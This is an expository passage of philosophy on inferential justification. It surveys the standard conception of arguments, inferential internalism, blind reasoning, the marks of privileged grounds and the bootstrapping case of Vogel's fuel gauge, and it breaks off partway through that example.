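On the standard conception, Aya's premises must *support* her conclusion, either alone or together with other propositions. Sven's state hardly suggests a theft unless he owns an umbrella and usually remembers to take it. If her argument relies on these further propositions, they must be *available* to her. For propositional justification, she must have justification for believing them, and for doxastic justification, she must justifiably believe them. If she has no idea whether Sven owns an umbrella, the fact that he owns one can't help her. But she doesn't need to have thought about how any of this bears on her conclusion.

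The argument must also be *non-circular*. Suppose Aya couldn't read Sven's expression and inferred that he was angry from her belief that someone had stolen his umbrella. She couldn't then use his anger as evidence of the theft. Finally, she must *base* her belief about the theft at least partly on her beliefs about Sven, and not only on, say, a horoscope that predicted a theft.

Malmgren suggests a rough test for whether someone has made an inference. If Aya had no justification for thinking that Sven was wet and angry, she would have none for believing in the theft. But if she lost her justification for believing in the theft, say by finding his umbrella in the hall, she could still see that he was wet and angry. The test can miss an inference when the person has a second source, such as a neighbour who saw the thief. It can also give a false positive, because one thing can depend on another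 without being explained by it. Malmgren would not be writing her paper if there were no oxygen on Earth, but the oxygen doesn't explain why she is writing it.

### Which argument does Aya have?

Aya looks like an easy case, but Malmgren argues that the standard conception is too incomplete to settle whether she meets its conditions.

One unsettled question is which forms of argument are good. Philosophers once commonly held that only deductive arguments, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, are good. Gilbert Harman argued that only inferences to the best explanation are. Others accept only arguments that fit the probability calculus. Many epistemologists instead use a list of clear examples. The list includes *modus ponens* ("if p then q; p; so q"), generalising from a large sample and inferring the best explanation, but excludes generalising from a single instance. It doesn't explain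 what makes the included forms good.

One could instead define a good argument as one that can produce justified belief in its conclusion through justified belief in its premises, a proposal Goldman considers in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*. This is plausible, but it would be circular for anyone who wants to explain inferential justification in terms of good arguments. Goldman adds that a speaker's justification may not pass to every hearer, so an argument that justifies Ines's belief might not justify someone else's.

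It is also unclear how to fill in an argument with unstated premises, which philosophers call an *enthymeme*. "Sven is wet and angry, so someone stole his umbrella" could be short for several arguments. It would be deductive if the unstated premise were that Sven is only ever wet and angry when someone has stolen his umbrella. It could be a generalisation from experience if Aya had often seen him in this state after thefts. Or she might be inferring the best explanation of what she sees. Malmgren thinks everyday clues can decide between these. If Aya has never seen Sven like this before, she has no statistics to rely on, and if questioned, she might answer "why else would he be angry and soaking wet?" Both clues suggest that she is inferring an explanation. Her argument's form may still be unclear, since Davey argues in *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation* that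 people often infer explanations in a different way, which Davey calls "immediate explanatory inference".

Even if Aya is inferring the best explanation, we still have to say when a statement of her argument is complete. The following versions are simplified from Malmgren's.

| Premises besides "Sven is wet and angry" | Does Aya justifiedly believe them? |
|---|---|
| None | There is nothing more to believe |
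| A theft is the best available explanation of his state | Probably |
| A theft makes his state more probable than any rival explanation does, and is a simple, precise and unified enough hypothesis | Probably not, since she may never have thought in these terms |

If the longest version of the argument is the complete one, many ordinary people who seem justified are not. If the shortest is complete, Aya easily meets the availability condition, but so does someone who reaches the same conclusion from the same premises by a bad rule or no rule. Something other than the premises would then have to distinguish Aya from that person.

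A compromise that included exactly the relevant propositions Aya justifiedly believes would make the availability condition impossible to fail, because whatever she didn't justifiedly believe would drop out of her argument. Formal logic helps with inferences such as "Sven is angry and wet, so he is angry", where the form of the argument shows which premises it needs. But arguments from samples and from explanations have no agreed logical form that would settle this. Malmgren suspects that the question of which premises to include may have no answer except by stipulation. If so, the standard conception would be a poor tool for telling inferential from non-inferential justification, though it wouldn't follow that Aya is unjustified.

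The problem also matters for Paul, who could argue, "I have a hunch that it is 21 degrees, so it is 21 degrees". He is justified in believing the only stated premise, and his hunches are in fact as accurate as a thermometer. Anyone who denies that he has an adequate argument must either require a further premise that his hunches are accurate or explain why this short argument isn't good.

### Premises that nobody has formed a belief about

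Even the short version of Aya's argument requires her to believe that Sven is wet and angry. Moretti and Piazza (2019), in *The many ways of the basing relation*, argue that people often infer things from premises they don't believe. Andrea glances at her watch, where the little hand points to 3 and the big hand to 12, and at once believes that it is three o'clock. She forms no belief about the hands. Her belief about the time is reasonable, but it goes beyond what she sees, which is the position of the hands.

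Moretti and Piazza call this an *enthymematic inference*. Andrea doesn't believe the premise, but her visual experience disposes her to believe it and justifies her in believing it. The experience also causes her belief about the time, and how it does so is shaped by her assumption that the time follows from the position of the hands. They suggest, as a sign of this, that she would mention the hands and say that the time follows from their position if someone asked why she thinks it is three.

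An inference can also be only partly enthymematic. Terence knows that John and Jack are indistinguishable twins. His secretary tells him that one of them is waiting for him, and he believes her. He seems to remember that Jack flew to Sydney yesterday for some months, and concludes that John is waiting. He never forms the intermediate belief that the visitor isn't Jack, although his apparent memory gives him justification for it.

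On this account, Andrea and Terence need justification for their premises but don't have to believe all of them. This makes adequate arguments much more common, because people rarely form a separate belief for each step. They still aren't universal, because Moretti and Piazza also require the believer to take the conclusion to follow from the premises. She meets this requirement if the conclusion would seem to her to follow if someone raised the question.

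That requirement matters a great deal in the cases that Malmgren (2018), in *Varieties of Inference?*, finds hard to classify. Peggy's field assistant describes an exotic bird in flight without naming it, and Peggy judges that it was a goat-eating nutcracker. She hasn't deliberated, and she can't say how she got from the description to the species or give more than a fragment of what makes her judgement reasonable. Malmgren assumes that some judgements like this are justified at least to some degree.

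Peggy's judgement looks inferential, since she would have no justification for it without the description. But when Malmgren tries to fill in the missing steps, the resulting arguments contain premises that Peggy doesn't justifiedly believe, and perhaps can't. Malmgren concludes that the availability condition is too strict and that something else must replace it. Moretti and Piazza could reply that Peggy's argument has just one premise, the description, and that it seems to her that a bird like that is a nutcracker. Her justification would then depend almost entirely on that seeming, so anyone who defends her this way must explain why her sense of what follows is any better than Paul's sense of the temperature.

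### Must the believer think that her premises support her conclusion?

*Inferential internalists* can explain what Paul lacks. They hold that a person who infers a conclusion must also be justified in believing that her premises support it. *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* (Kearl 2023) sets out Richard Fumerton's well-known version, on which a person is justified in inferring a hypothesis H from evidence E only if she is justified in believing E and in believing that E makes H probable. Ines meets this requirement because she has checked her thermometer, but Paul doesn't, because he has no reason to think that a hunch of his makes any temperature probable.

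The belief that links E to H need not be another premise. In an example from Leite's *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, someone infers that a solution is acidic because the litmus paper turned red. She believes that red litmus is good evidence of acid, but Leite describes this belief as what she relies on when she treats the colour as relevant to the conclusion, rather than as another premise. If every such belief had to be a premise, she would need a further belief linking the enlarged set of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end, as in Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise.

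BonJour justifies a demand of this kind by the duty he invoked against Norman, the duty to reflect critically on one's beliefs. A person who reflects on an inference will ask whether its premises make the conclusion likely. If she has nothing to suggest that they do, the conclusion is only a guess from her perspective.

Leite starts from the similar idea that others can hold people responsible for their beliefs because people can change their beliefs by weighing reasons. Suppose a man moves from a premise to a conclusion without regarding the premise as a reason. If the step is reliable, it is no accident that he is right. But as far as he can tell, he would be right only by luck, so Leite considers the step irresponsible.

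Leite supports this with an example about action. At dinner, your friend gets up and tells you to finish her dessert, but the restaurant is so noisy that you don't hear her. You eat it while she is away. You had her permission, but you are open to criticism because you didn't know you had it. Similarly, the reliability of an inference may give someone a sort of permission to draw the conclusion, but she acts badly if she draws it with no idea that she has that permission.

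Another of Leite's arguments comes from the way people defend beliefs. A man believes that his lawn has moles, and gives as his reasons its holes, hillocks and collapsed tunnels. Someone who knows nothing about gardening asks whether these are good reasons, and he replies that he has no view on the matter. The reply is bizarre, and Leite takes this as evidence that anyone who offers a reason must regard it as a good one, and isn't justified otherwise.

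The mole example supports the first of these conclusions better than the second. The man presents the holes as relevant when he offers them as a reason, and then he takes that back. It doesn't follow that he was unjustified before anyone asked, when he merely saw the holes and believed there were moles. The case shows what people must think to defend a belief, and a reliabilist can accept that while denying that a justified believer must be able to defend it.

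The obvious objection to inferential internalism is that it excludes unreflective thinkers. A dog or a two-year-old has no beliefs about what supports what. Leite accepts this and replies that mature people can have kinds of justification that dogs and toddlers can't, because they have abilities that make them responsible for their beliefs. The reply is consistent but concedes a lot, because if the toddler's beliefs have some other good status, a reliabilist can say that this status is justification and that Leite has described something more, which adults ought to aim for. The reply also doesn't help with Peggy's case, since she is an adult. She would need a justified belief that the description supports her identification, and it is unclear how she would get one if she can't say what in the description matters.

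### From "it will rain" to "I believe it will rain"

Reliabilists and their opponents usually agree about which inferences are good. Inferring a temperature from a thermometer reading is reliable because the reading is evidence of the temperature. In *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, Barnett examines an inference that is reliable even though its premise is not evidence for its conclusion.

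Gareth Evans remarked that if someone asks you whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about the world, not by examining your own mind. Alex Byrne developed this into the proposal that people typically find out what they believe by inference. For example, Ines concludes that it will rain and infers from this that she believes it will rain. This inference almost never goes wrong, because nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it. Even if it stays dry, Ines is right that she believed it would rain.

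Imagine that it rains on 40 days out of 100. Ines seldom looks at the forecast and expects rain on only 12 of the days, 10 of which turn out to be wet. If she takes Byrne's step on each of those 12 days, she reaches a true conclusion about her own mind 12 times out of 12. But the rain itself is poor evidence of what she believes, since

P(Ines believes it will rain | it will rain) = 10/40 = 0.25.

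Barnett distinguishes two forms of reliabilism about knowledge by inference. *Evidential reliabilism* requires the fact stated in the premise to be a reliable indicator of the conclusion. *Inferential reliabilism* requires only that inferring the conclusion from the premise be a reliable way of forming beliefs. If Ines relied on a broken barometer, she would fail both tests. Her inference from the premise that it is raining to the conclusion that she believes it is raining passes only the second test.

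Barnett argues that such a step gives no justification, because "it will rain" isn't a good reason for Ines to think that she believes it. One of his arguments is that if one thing is a good reason for another, a person should be able to suppose the first and accept the second under that supposition. If Ines supposes that the barometer reads "low", and she knows that it works, she can accept that the pressure is low. But if she supposes that the number of stars is even, she can't accept that she believes it is even. If she could, she could also assert "if the number of stars is even, I believe that it is", and something similar for every other proposition, so she would have to think of herself as omniscient.

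Another argument concerns confidence. If rain would cancel a tennis match, someone who is fairly sure it will rain can be about equally sure there will be no match. But suppose Ines is only fairly sure it will rain and has not made up her mind. She shouldn't be fairly sure that she believes it will rain, because she is in a position to know that she doesn't believe it yet.

Barnett also argues that a premise is a good reason for a conclusion only if one has some prior justification for ruling out that the premise is true and the conclusion false. Before Ines has formed a view about the weather, she can't rule out that it will rain without her believing it. She can't use the premise that it will rain to rule this out, since rain is part of that possibility. This argument should trouble reliabilists less, because many of them already reject the principle. They think someone can learn the pressure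 from a barometer that works, even if she had no earlier reason to trust it. Barnett replies that they face an awkward choice. They can say that she is justified in believing that the pressure is low but not in denying that the barometer wrongly reads "low", or they can say that the reading itself justifies her in denying this. Only the second option has a plausible counterpart in the case of rain, since someone who knows that she expects rain can surely deny that it will rain without her expecting it.

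The arguments from supposition and confidence show that a reliable step can lack a good argument, but they don't show that reliably formed beliefs can be unjustified. When Ines believes that she expects rain, her belief is surely justified, and Barnett denies only that the coming rain is her reason for it. The case is therefore at least as much a problem for the view that every justified belief needs an argument as for the view that reliable grounds are enough. Ines may not have heard herself talk about the weather or watched herself pack an umbrella, and it is hard to see what other argument she might have.

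A reliabilist can answer Barnett in more than one way. Byrne compares the step to a rule of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, that lets one infer that a proved theorem is necessarily true. The rule doesn't apply to something one has merely assumed. A reliabilist might likewise say that the step from rain to belief works only for someone who really believes that it will rain, so we should expect it to fail when someone only supposes that it will. This reply is coherent, but it implies that a good reason for a conclusion need not tend to show that the conclusion is true.

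A better answer is that Ines has a reliable way of detecting her own beliefs, which justifies her without supplying a premise, so she isn't making an inference. Goldman's theory gives reliabilists an independent reason to say this. Suppose that Ines expects rain only because she wants an excuse to stay in. Her belief about the weather is unjustified, but her belief that she expects rain seems justified. Under Goldman's rule for inference, an unjustified input would make the output unjustified too. The rule doesn't apply if she is detecting her belief rather than reasoning from it. Barnett objects that anyone who says this must explain how a mental state can justify a belief without giving the believer a reason, but foundationalists already need an explanation of that kind for visual experience.

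Barnett's case is also a problem for internalists who require only a justified belief that the inferential step is reliable. Anyone with the right concepts can work out that the step from "it will rain" to "I believe it will rain" is reliable, so these internalists would have to accept it as a good inference. Fumerton's and Leite's versions of internalism avoid this because they require a justified belief that the premise supports the conclusion.

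### Knowing how to infer

In both versions, what a person may infer depends on her evidence, including her beliefs about what supports what. Kearl argues that it also depends on her competence. Ed is an expert on birds and Neil is a beginner. They hear the same song, and both recognise that it sounds like a predatory bird's. Neil, who has never heard of birds that mimic others, concludes that the bird is a predator. Ed concludes only that it is either a predator or a mimic. Each seems to be reasoning well, and nobody can blame Neil for ignoring a possibility he didn't know about.

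Ed's greater competence makes his conclusion more cautious. An *evidentialist* about inference, who holds that a person's evidence alone determines what she may infer, can explain this by saying that Ed has more evidence than Neil, because Ed also has the background belief that a song like this comes from either a predator or a mimic. Kearl accepts this explanation for competences that people acquire by learning facts, but argues that it can't cover every competence. Some are *basic*, meaning that people use them to learn other things and need not have acquired them by reasoning. Kearl's main example is generalising from observed cases.

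Larry and Moe each watch someone draw 99 balls from an urn that holds 100, and all of them are black. Larry justifiedly believes that the draws make it probable that the last ball is black, so he infers that it is. Moe's most trusted colleagues have told him, wrongly, that the draws don't make this probable. He believes them but still comes to believe that the last ball is black.

The arithmetic shows why competence might matter here. If a person begins by treating every possible number of black balls, from 0 to 100, as equally likely, then after the 99 draws the probability that the last ball is black is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If he instead begins by treating each ball's colour as the result of a separate fair coin toss, the probability is still 50 per cent, because the other tosses are no evidence about the last one. So the draws alone don't determine what to conclude, and he also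 needs a way of learning from them.

For Fumerton, this would be a justified belief that the draws make the conclusion probable. Moe has no such belief, so on that view his inference has no merit. Kearl thinks it has some merit, because Moe responds correctly to what he has seen even though he has been misled about what it shows. Kearl compares him to Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that morality requires him to turn Jim in.

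Another version of Larry, which Kearl mentions in a note, supports this view more convincingly than Moe does. This Larry has no evidence about how the draws bear on the last ball. He simply sees 99 black balls and expects another, and it is hard to call his belief unjustified. He also has no defeater, whereas the testimony of Moe's colleagues looks like one, much as Steph's did in the gallery. And Kearl claims only that Moe's inference has some initial justification, which may fall short of full rationality.

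An evidentialist could say that Larry's ability to generalise is part of his evidence. Kearl objects that the ability is unlike evidence, because it doesn't raise the probability that the last ball is black and Larry couldn't base a belief about the ball on it. Kearl thinks it instead guides how Larry uses his evidence. Kearl's own view, *inferential dogmatism*, is that someone who knows how to make a basic kind of inference has immediate but defeasible justification for making it, even without believing that the premises support the conclusion. If this is right, Ines's argument is adequate partly because of an ability she doesn't have to defend. When she trusts her thermometer because it agreed with two others last week, she is generalising from past cases, and she can be justified in doing so without an argument that the past is a guide to the present.

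## Which grounds can justify without an argument?

When Ines generalises from last week's comparison of thermometers, she takes a step she has no argument for. Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) suggests that all reasoning depends on such steps. In it, Achilles tries to make a tortoise accept a conclusion from Euclid about the sides of a triangle. The Tortoise accepts Euclid's premises but asks why it must accept what follows from them. Nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi 2017), but it is now a classic of the philosophy of logic.

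### The Tortoise's extra premises

The same thing can happen to Ines's argument about the temperature. She reasons by *modus ponens*:

- (1) If the thermometer reads 21, it is 21 degrees.
- (2) The thermometer reads 21.
- (Z) So it is 21 degrees.

Suppose the Tortoise accepts (1) and (2) but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept that Z follows, and it agrees, provided that he writes this down as another premise:

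- (3) If (1) and (2) are true, Z is true.

The Tortoise now accepts three premises and still doesn't accept Z. To reach Z, it would have to combine the truth of (1) and (2) with the conditional in (3), and that is modus ponens again. So Achilles writes:

- (4) If (1), (2) and (3) are true, Z is true.

Line 5 will be "if lines 1 to 4 are true, Z is true", and every later line will follow the same pattern. However many lines Achilles adds, he still needs one more use of modus ponens to get from the list to Z. When Carroll's narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written about a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

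Line 3 is true, and the Tortoise is right to accept it. Achilles wrongly thinks that another premise could replace an inference. A person who accepts some premises must still draw the conclusion, and if she always needed an argument for doing so first, she would never draw one. So if anyone has inferential justification, someone must be justified in making an inference without first arguing that it is a good one.

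### Blind reasoning

Inferential internalists can accept all this, because the belief about support that they require need not be a further premise. Paul Boghossian also argues against them.

In *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian and Williamson take opposite sides on how deduction can justify a belief. In Boghossian's example, he believes that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees from the calendar that it is the 20th and concludes that she is playing today. He is justified in believing his premises, and this justification doesn't depend on the conclusion. He asks what else has to be true for the inference to justify his conclusion.

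A valid inference can still leave its conclusion unjustified. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s after more than three centuries of attempts, says that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* is not equal to *zⁿ* for any positive whole numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2. Someone who had never heard of the proof, and who jumped from the description of the numbers to the inequality, would never go wrong, but her conclusions would be unjustified. One might restrict the rule to simple inferences, but Boghossian replies that "simple" must then mean something like "easy to see to be valid", so the justification would come from seeing the validity.

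Perhaps, then, he must be able to know by reflection that his premises are a good reason for his conclusion. He could try to work this out by reasoning, but he would need modus ponens to do so. BonJour thinks that people can directly see that such inferences are valid, by a kind of rational insight. Boghossian doubts that anyone has explained what this insight is. Even if he had it, he would still have to apply it to the concert:

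- Every inference by modus ponens is valid.
- The inference about Argerich is an inference by modus ponens.
- So the inference about Argerich is valid.

To apply the general rule to this case, he reasons that if something is an inference by modus ponens, it is valid, that this is such an inference, and that it is therefore valid. This reasoning itself uses modus ponens, so he would already have to be justified in using it. An insight into the single inference about Argerich wouldn't help. He would then have to reason that if an inference is valid and he is justified in believing its premises, he is justified in drawing its conclusion, and applying that principle to this inference also uses modus ponens.

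The philosopher Crispin Wright suggested a way out for the internalist, which is that seeing that an inference is valid might justify the conclusion directly, just as seeing a blue sky justifies the belief that it is blue. Boghossian thinks the step from "this follows" to "I am justified in believing this" is too big for that. He compares it to seeing dark clouds, which doesn't directly justify the belief that it will rain. Wright's suggestion also wouldn't help anyone who thinks that every justified belief needs an argument, because seeing that an inference is valid would itself be a privileged ground.

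Boghossian concludes that some reasoning must be *blind but blameless*. It is blind because the thinker could not find a justification for it by reflection. He takes the word "blind" from Wittgenstein's remark about rules, "I obey the rule blindly."

Not every blind step can be acceptable, since the leap to Fermat's theorem is blind too. Gilbert Harman thinks people are justified in keeping whatever beliefs and methods they start with until a conflict in their views gives them a reason to change. Boghossian objects that nobody can say which views conflict without already knowing which inferences are good. Another option is to list the good rules without explaining what makes them good. Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, find it hard to believe that no explanation is needed. They compare inference to the best explanation with inference to the *third-worst*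 explanation, a rule that uses different standards and so leads to explanations that are among the worst by the usual standards. Surely, they think, something explains why people may use the rule that picks the best.

### Thermometers and eyesight

Ines may rely on her thermometer only if she has some independent reason to trust it. She doesn't need to have tested that particular thermometer, since she might know that shop thermometers are usually accurate. But she can't just check it against itself. Schechter's *Internalism and Entitlement to Rules and Methods* adds the case of a complicated device that produces an English sentence at the press of a button. Nobody would be justified in believing its sentences without an independent reason to think they tend to be true. Many people would say the same about the oracle at Delphi or a witness in court, although this is more controversial.

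If Ines needs a reason to trust a thermometer, it is natural to think she also needs one to trust her eyes, or modus ponens. Schechter calls the generalised view *Extreme Method Internalism*. It holds that a person is justified in using a method if and only if, and because, she has an independently justified belief that the method is reliable or otherwise good.

The trouble comes from adding a second claim, which Schechter finds even more plausible: a belief is justified because the thinker reached it by a method she was justified in using. Together, the two claims lead to a regress. Ines is justified in relying on the thermometer because she justifiably believes that it is accurate. That belief is justified because she reached it by generalising, which she was justified in doing. She was justified in generalising because she justifiably believes that generalising is reliable. She must have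 reached that belief, too, by a method she was justified in using, and so on.

The problem is that each bit of justification comes from an earlier one, and nothing explains how there came to be any. Even an infinite mind would face this, so it isn't quite the usual complaint that finite people can't have infinitely many beliefs. Schechter admits to having no elaborate argument that explanations must end somewhere, only a strong intuition that they must. An infinitist could reject this intuition, but she would be giving up one of the most natural thoughts about explanation to keep a generalisation from thermometers.

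According to Schechter, the generalisation goes wrong by ignoring the difference between basic methods and others. A *basic method* is one that a thinker uses without relying on any further method. Ines relies on the thermometer by looking at it, remembering last week and generalising, so relying on it isn't a basic method for her. Seeing and modus ponens are plausibly basic. The demand for an independent reason is right for methods that aren't basic, but it can't apply to all the basic ones.

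However, the distinction is psychological and doesn't by itself make anyone justified. Paul doesn't reach his temperatures by another method, so his hunches are as basic for him as his eyesight. If all basic methods were exempt from needing an argument, he would be better off than Ines would be if she had never checked her thermometer, just because he has no idea how he reaches his temperatures. So only some basic methods can be exempt.

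### Three reasons to demand more

The thermometer is the first of three motives for internalism that Schechter examines. It supports a demand that nobody could meet.

Another motive is the idea that responsible people can defend what they believe. On Schechter's generous interpretation, a defence need not convince a sceptic, and it may explain why the belief is acceptable instead of arguing that it is true. Small children and animals are exempt, because nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. But the believer must be rationally satisfied with the defence, so it can't be trivial or grossly circular.

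If methods need defences as well, the demand is again too strong. One might defend inference to the best explanation by arguing that its reliability best explains its past success, but this defence uses the rule it is supposed to defend. Someone who defends modus ponens as intuitively obvious relies on her intuitions, and then she needs a defence of that method. She can defend some of her methods by using others, but she can't defend them all without going in a circle. Some internalists require a defence only for inferences, not for perception, but Schechter sees nothing in the idea of responsibility that would justify this exemption. He thinks defending one's methods is an ideal that people ought to pursue but can't fully reach, and that falling short of it doesn't make their beliefs unjustified.

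The remaining motive comes from sceptical scenarios. Renée, whom the demon deceives, seems as justified as someone with real coffee. Since people might merely be excusing her because of the demon, Schechter offers a case without one. In this case, with some details filled in, you see a letter on the doormat and believe that the post has come. Your double has an exactly similar experience, but hers is a hallucination caused partly by her unconscious wish for a letter. She seems as justified as you are when you imagine being her, but she seems to be engaged in a strange sort of wishful thinking when you consider her from outside.

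Schechter has no decisive objection to the view that justification depends only on the thinker's point of view, but he doesn't think such divided reactions establish it. Even if the view is true, it doesn't require thinkers to have an argument or a belief about their methods, so its defenders still have to explain which experiences and inferences can justify a belief without an argument.

### What makes a ground privileged?

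Philosophers have proposed several marks of privilege. They often state them for methods instead of grounds, but a privileged method can supply privileged grounds. For example, if a person may use sight without an argument, then what she sees can be a privileged ground. Leaving aside any defeaters, the marks lead to different conclusions about Paul.

| Mark | A ground is privileged when | Do Paul's hunches qualify? |
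|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Believing on such grounds usually leads to truth | Yes |
| Concept possession | Nobody could have the concepts involved without making the step | No, since people can think about temperature without having hunches |
| Indispensability | A project that reason requires would fail if the method didn't work | No, since he can use a thermometer |
| Proper function | The belief comes from a faculty that is designed for truth and working properly | That depends on where his hunches come from |
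| How things seem | The ground consists in its seeming to the person that the claim is true | Only if the room seems to him to be at 21 degrees |
| Unearned entitlement | Inquiry has to take the source for granted, or the source has a default claim to trust | Probably not |

**Reliability.** Reliabilists can treat basic methods differently from instruments. They can say that sight justifies beliefs without an argument because it usually produces true ones, while relying on a thermometer still requires a justified belief that it is reliable. But a basic rule of believing one very complicated mathematical truth, whatever one starts from, never produces a false belief either, because that truth is necessary. Schechter thinks using this rule would be irresponsible. A reliabilist might answer that it isn't a genuine method, and Enoch and Schechter do exclude arbitrary lists of beliefs from what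 they call methods. That answer doesn't work for the leap to Fermat's theorem, which follows a general pattern. A reliabilist could say that anyone who makes the leap has a defeater, since she should know that people can't judge such things at a glance. Goldman gave the same reply about Norman, but it is weaker for someone too inexperienced to know people's limits here.

**Concept possession.** Boghossian proposes that people may use a rule blindly if they couldn't have one of its concepts without using it. Modus ponens seems to qualify, since someone who was never inclined to infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" would not understand "if". A person can hardly be blamed for not checking the rule before using it, because she couldn't have had the thought she was supposed to check without already using the rule.

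People can invent concepts that come with bad rules of inference. The logician Arthur Prior invented "tonk", which allows one to infer "*A* tonk *B*" from *A*, and *B* from "*A* tonk *B*". Together, these rules allow one to infer any statement from any other. The slur "boche" allows its users to infer that someone is cruel from the fact that he is German. Boghossian's own example is "aqua", whose rules are that whatever is water is aqua, and whatever is aqua is H₂O. If having the concept were enough to justify using its rules, a person could learn the chemistry of water by making up a word.

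Boghossian replies that "tonk" expresses no concept, since nobody could be prepared to infer everything from anything. "Aqua" does express a concept, but a defective one, because nobody can have it without believing that there is such a stuff. A careful thinker would say only "*if* there is a stuff like this, it is aqua". The concept of a neutrino works this way, so physicists can share it while disagreeing about whether neutrinos exist. But nobody could introduce "if" this cautiously without already using "if", so a thinker who reasons with it is blameless.

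This is ingenious, but it relies mostly on blamelessness. In *Immediate Warrant, Epistemic Responsibility, and Moorean Dogmatism*, Leite (2008) describes a man whose whole community predicts battles from tea leaves and who has no way of finding out that the method doesn't work. He has done everything one could ask of him, but the leaves still give him no reason to expect a victory. Boghossian leaves open whether a blameless rule must also be valid, and the tea-leaf case suggests that such a rule must at least have some connection with truth.

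Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, argue that concepts can't provide the basic explanation. If "if" justifies its rule and "aqua" doesn't, the explanation must lie in principles about blame and responsibility, and there is no obvious reason why these should apply only to rules that belong to concepts. It is also unclear how the account could extend to memory or sight. Williamson, in his half of *Blind Reasoning*, attacks the assumption that understanding "if" requires using modus ponens. *Inferentialism and the Epistemology of Logic* (2012) answers his examples and those of Paolo Casalegno, who imagines people who understand a logical word but can't make the inference. Boghossian has since grown less confident, and in *What is inference?* (2012) he warns that a correct account of inference threatens to undermine explanations like his own.

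**Indispensability.** Enoch and Schechter begin with a story by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A blind man is lost in the mountains and feels a path with his stick. He doesn't know whether the path leads to safety or over a cliff. He is right to follow it, because if it doesn't get him out, nothing will.

They think that reason requires everyone to engage in certain projects, such as explaining the world, deciding what to do, planning and evaluating one's own thinking. A person is justified in using a basic method if she can succeed in such a project by using it, and can't succeed if the method is ineffective. Inference to the best explanation qualifies because, if it didn't work, people like us could not make sense of the world. Modus ponens qualifies because planning depends on it. To carry out a plan to take an umbrella if it rains, a person has to notice the rain and conclude that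 it is time to take the umbrella.

Inference to the third-worst explanation doesn't qualify as justified, because nobody could explain much by using it. A harder case is a jealous god who rewards mystical contemplation with true explanations and frustrates anyone who uses ordinary reasoning. To a contemplator who knows nothing of the god, the method seems indispensable, yet he seems to have no justification for using it. Enoch and Schechter reply that if the god supplies the successes, the contemplator doesn't achieve them *by contemplating*. If contemplation works more like a sense, perhaps he is justified. They are willing to accept any odd cases that remain.

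The more serious doubt is whether this is the right sort of justification. The blind man is justified in following the path, but not in believing that it leads to safety. Enoch and Schechter answer that reason requires us to try to explain the world, but doesn't require us to survive. They also say that indispensability is the philosopher's explanation of why the thinker may start where she does, not the thinker's own evidence. That is a good reply to the charge of confusing usefulness with evidence, but some doubt remains, because reason can require a project that is hopeless. So it matters that they also require success to be possible. They admit that this makes their view externalist, and that someone in Renée's position may be unjustified.

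**Proper function.** Alvin Plantinga holds that a true belief is knowledge only if it comes from faculties that are working properly in a suitable environment, according to a design aimed at truth and likely to achieve it. Schechter adapts the idea to justification. Memory qualifies if its function is to preserve true beliefs and it is working properly. But Truetemp's implant might qualify too, since someone designed it to produce accurate thoughts and it works perfectly. One can exclude the implant by saying that a faculty gets its function from its evolutionary history, as the heart does. But then a person formed by chance when lightning struck a swamp would have no functions and no justified beliefs, even if she could see well. Schechter would avoid this by letting a part's function depend on what it enables the whole system to do. That makes the account similar to Ernest Sosa's, which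 compares good believing to a skilled archer's shot. But on this account the implant seems to qualify again, because it enables Truetemp to tell the temperature.

**How things seem.** According to Michael Huemer's *phenomenal conservatism*, if something seems true to a person and she has no defeater, she has at least some justification for believing it. If a hat looks blue to her, she needs no argument from the look to the colour. One objection is that a seeming can have a bad cause. The double who hallucinates a letter because she wants one has the same seeming as the person who sees it. Huemer's followers can reply that she is justified, because as far as she can tell she is looking at a letter, and that she would lose her justification if she learned about the wish. Schechter describes a person who leaps from some axioms to a difficult theorem and has a strong intuition that such leaps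 are reliable. He thinks the intuition gives her no justification at all. One could reply that it gives her a little, which she loses as soon as she remembers how often people misjudge mathematics. Schechter also doubts that people have such intuitions about many of their basic rules. They may use modus ponens without having any intuition that it is reliable.

**Unearned entitlement.** Wright starts from Wittgenstein's comparison of certain assumptions to hinges, which must stay fixed for a door to turn. Nobody can investigate anything without trusting some of their faculties, so Wright thinks people are entitled to trust their senses without evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports Duncan Pritchard's objection that this makes trusting them practically sensible but gives no reason to think they are reliable. A society that had always consulted crystal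 balls might also claim that it couldn't inquire without them. Wright can reply that it could, since people can observe the world without crystal balls. But if the society counts nothing as inquiry unless it involves a crystal ball, he needs to explain what is wrong with that without appealing to the balls' bad record.

Tyler Burge uses the idea of entitlement more widely. He thinks people are entitled to accept what others tell them, as long as they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. A visitor can therefore believe a stranger's directions to the station without first checking whether strangers are reliable. The principle also covers what an undetected liar says. Burge can say that the hearer is entitled to believe the lie until she has a reason for suspicion, just as a misleading experience can justify a belief. This won't satisfy someone who thinks jurors need independent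 grounds for trusting a witness.

Indispensability and seemings look more promising together than alone. Our need to find our way around can explain why it is responsible to trust sight at all, but not why *this* experience justifies believing that the hat is blue rather than green. The way the hat looks can explain that. Together, the two grounds would exclude Paul's case and the leap to Fermat's theorem without requiring a child to argue for what she sees. Renée's case would still be a problem if success has to be possible.

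### The fuel gauge that vouched for itself

Any mark of privilege lets some source justify beliefs before the believer has reason to think the source is reliable. Jonathan Vogel devised a case that seems to show this makes it too easy to learn that a source is reliable.

Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge. She trusts it, but has never checked it and has no evidence either way about its accuracy. On Monday she reasons as follows:

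1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge is right.

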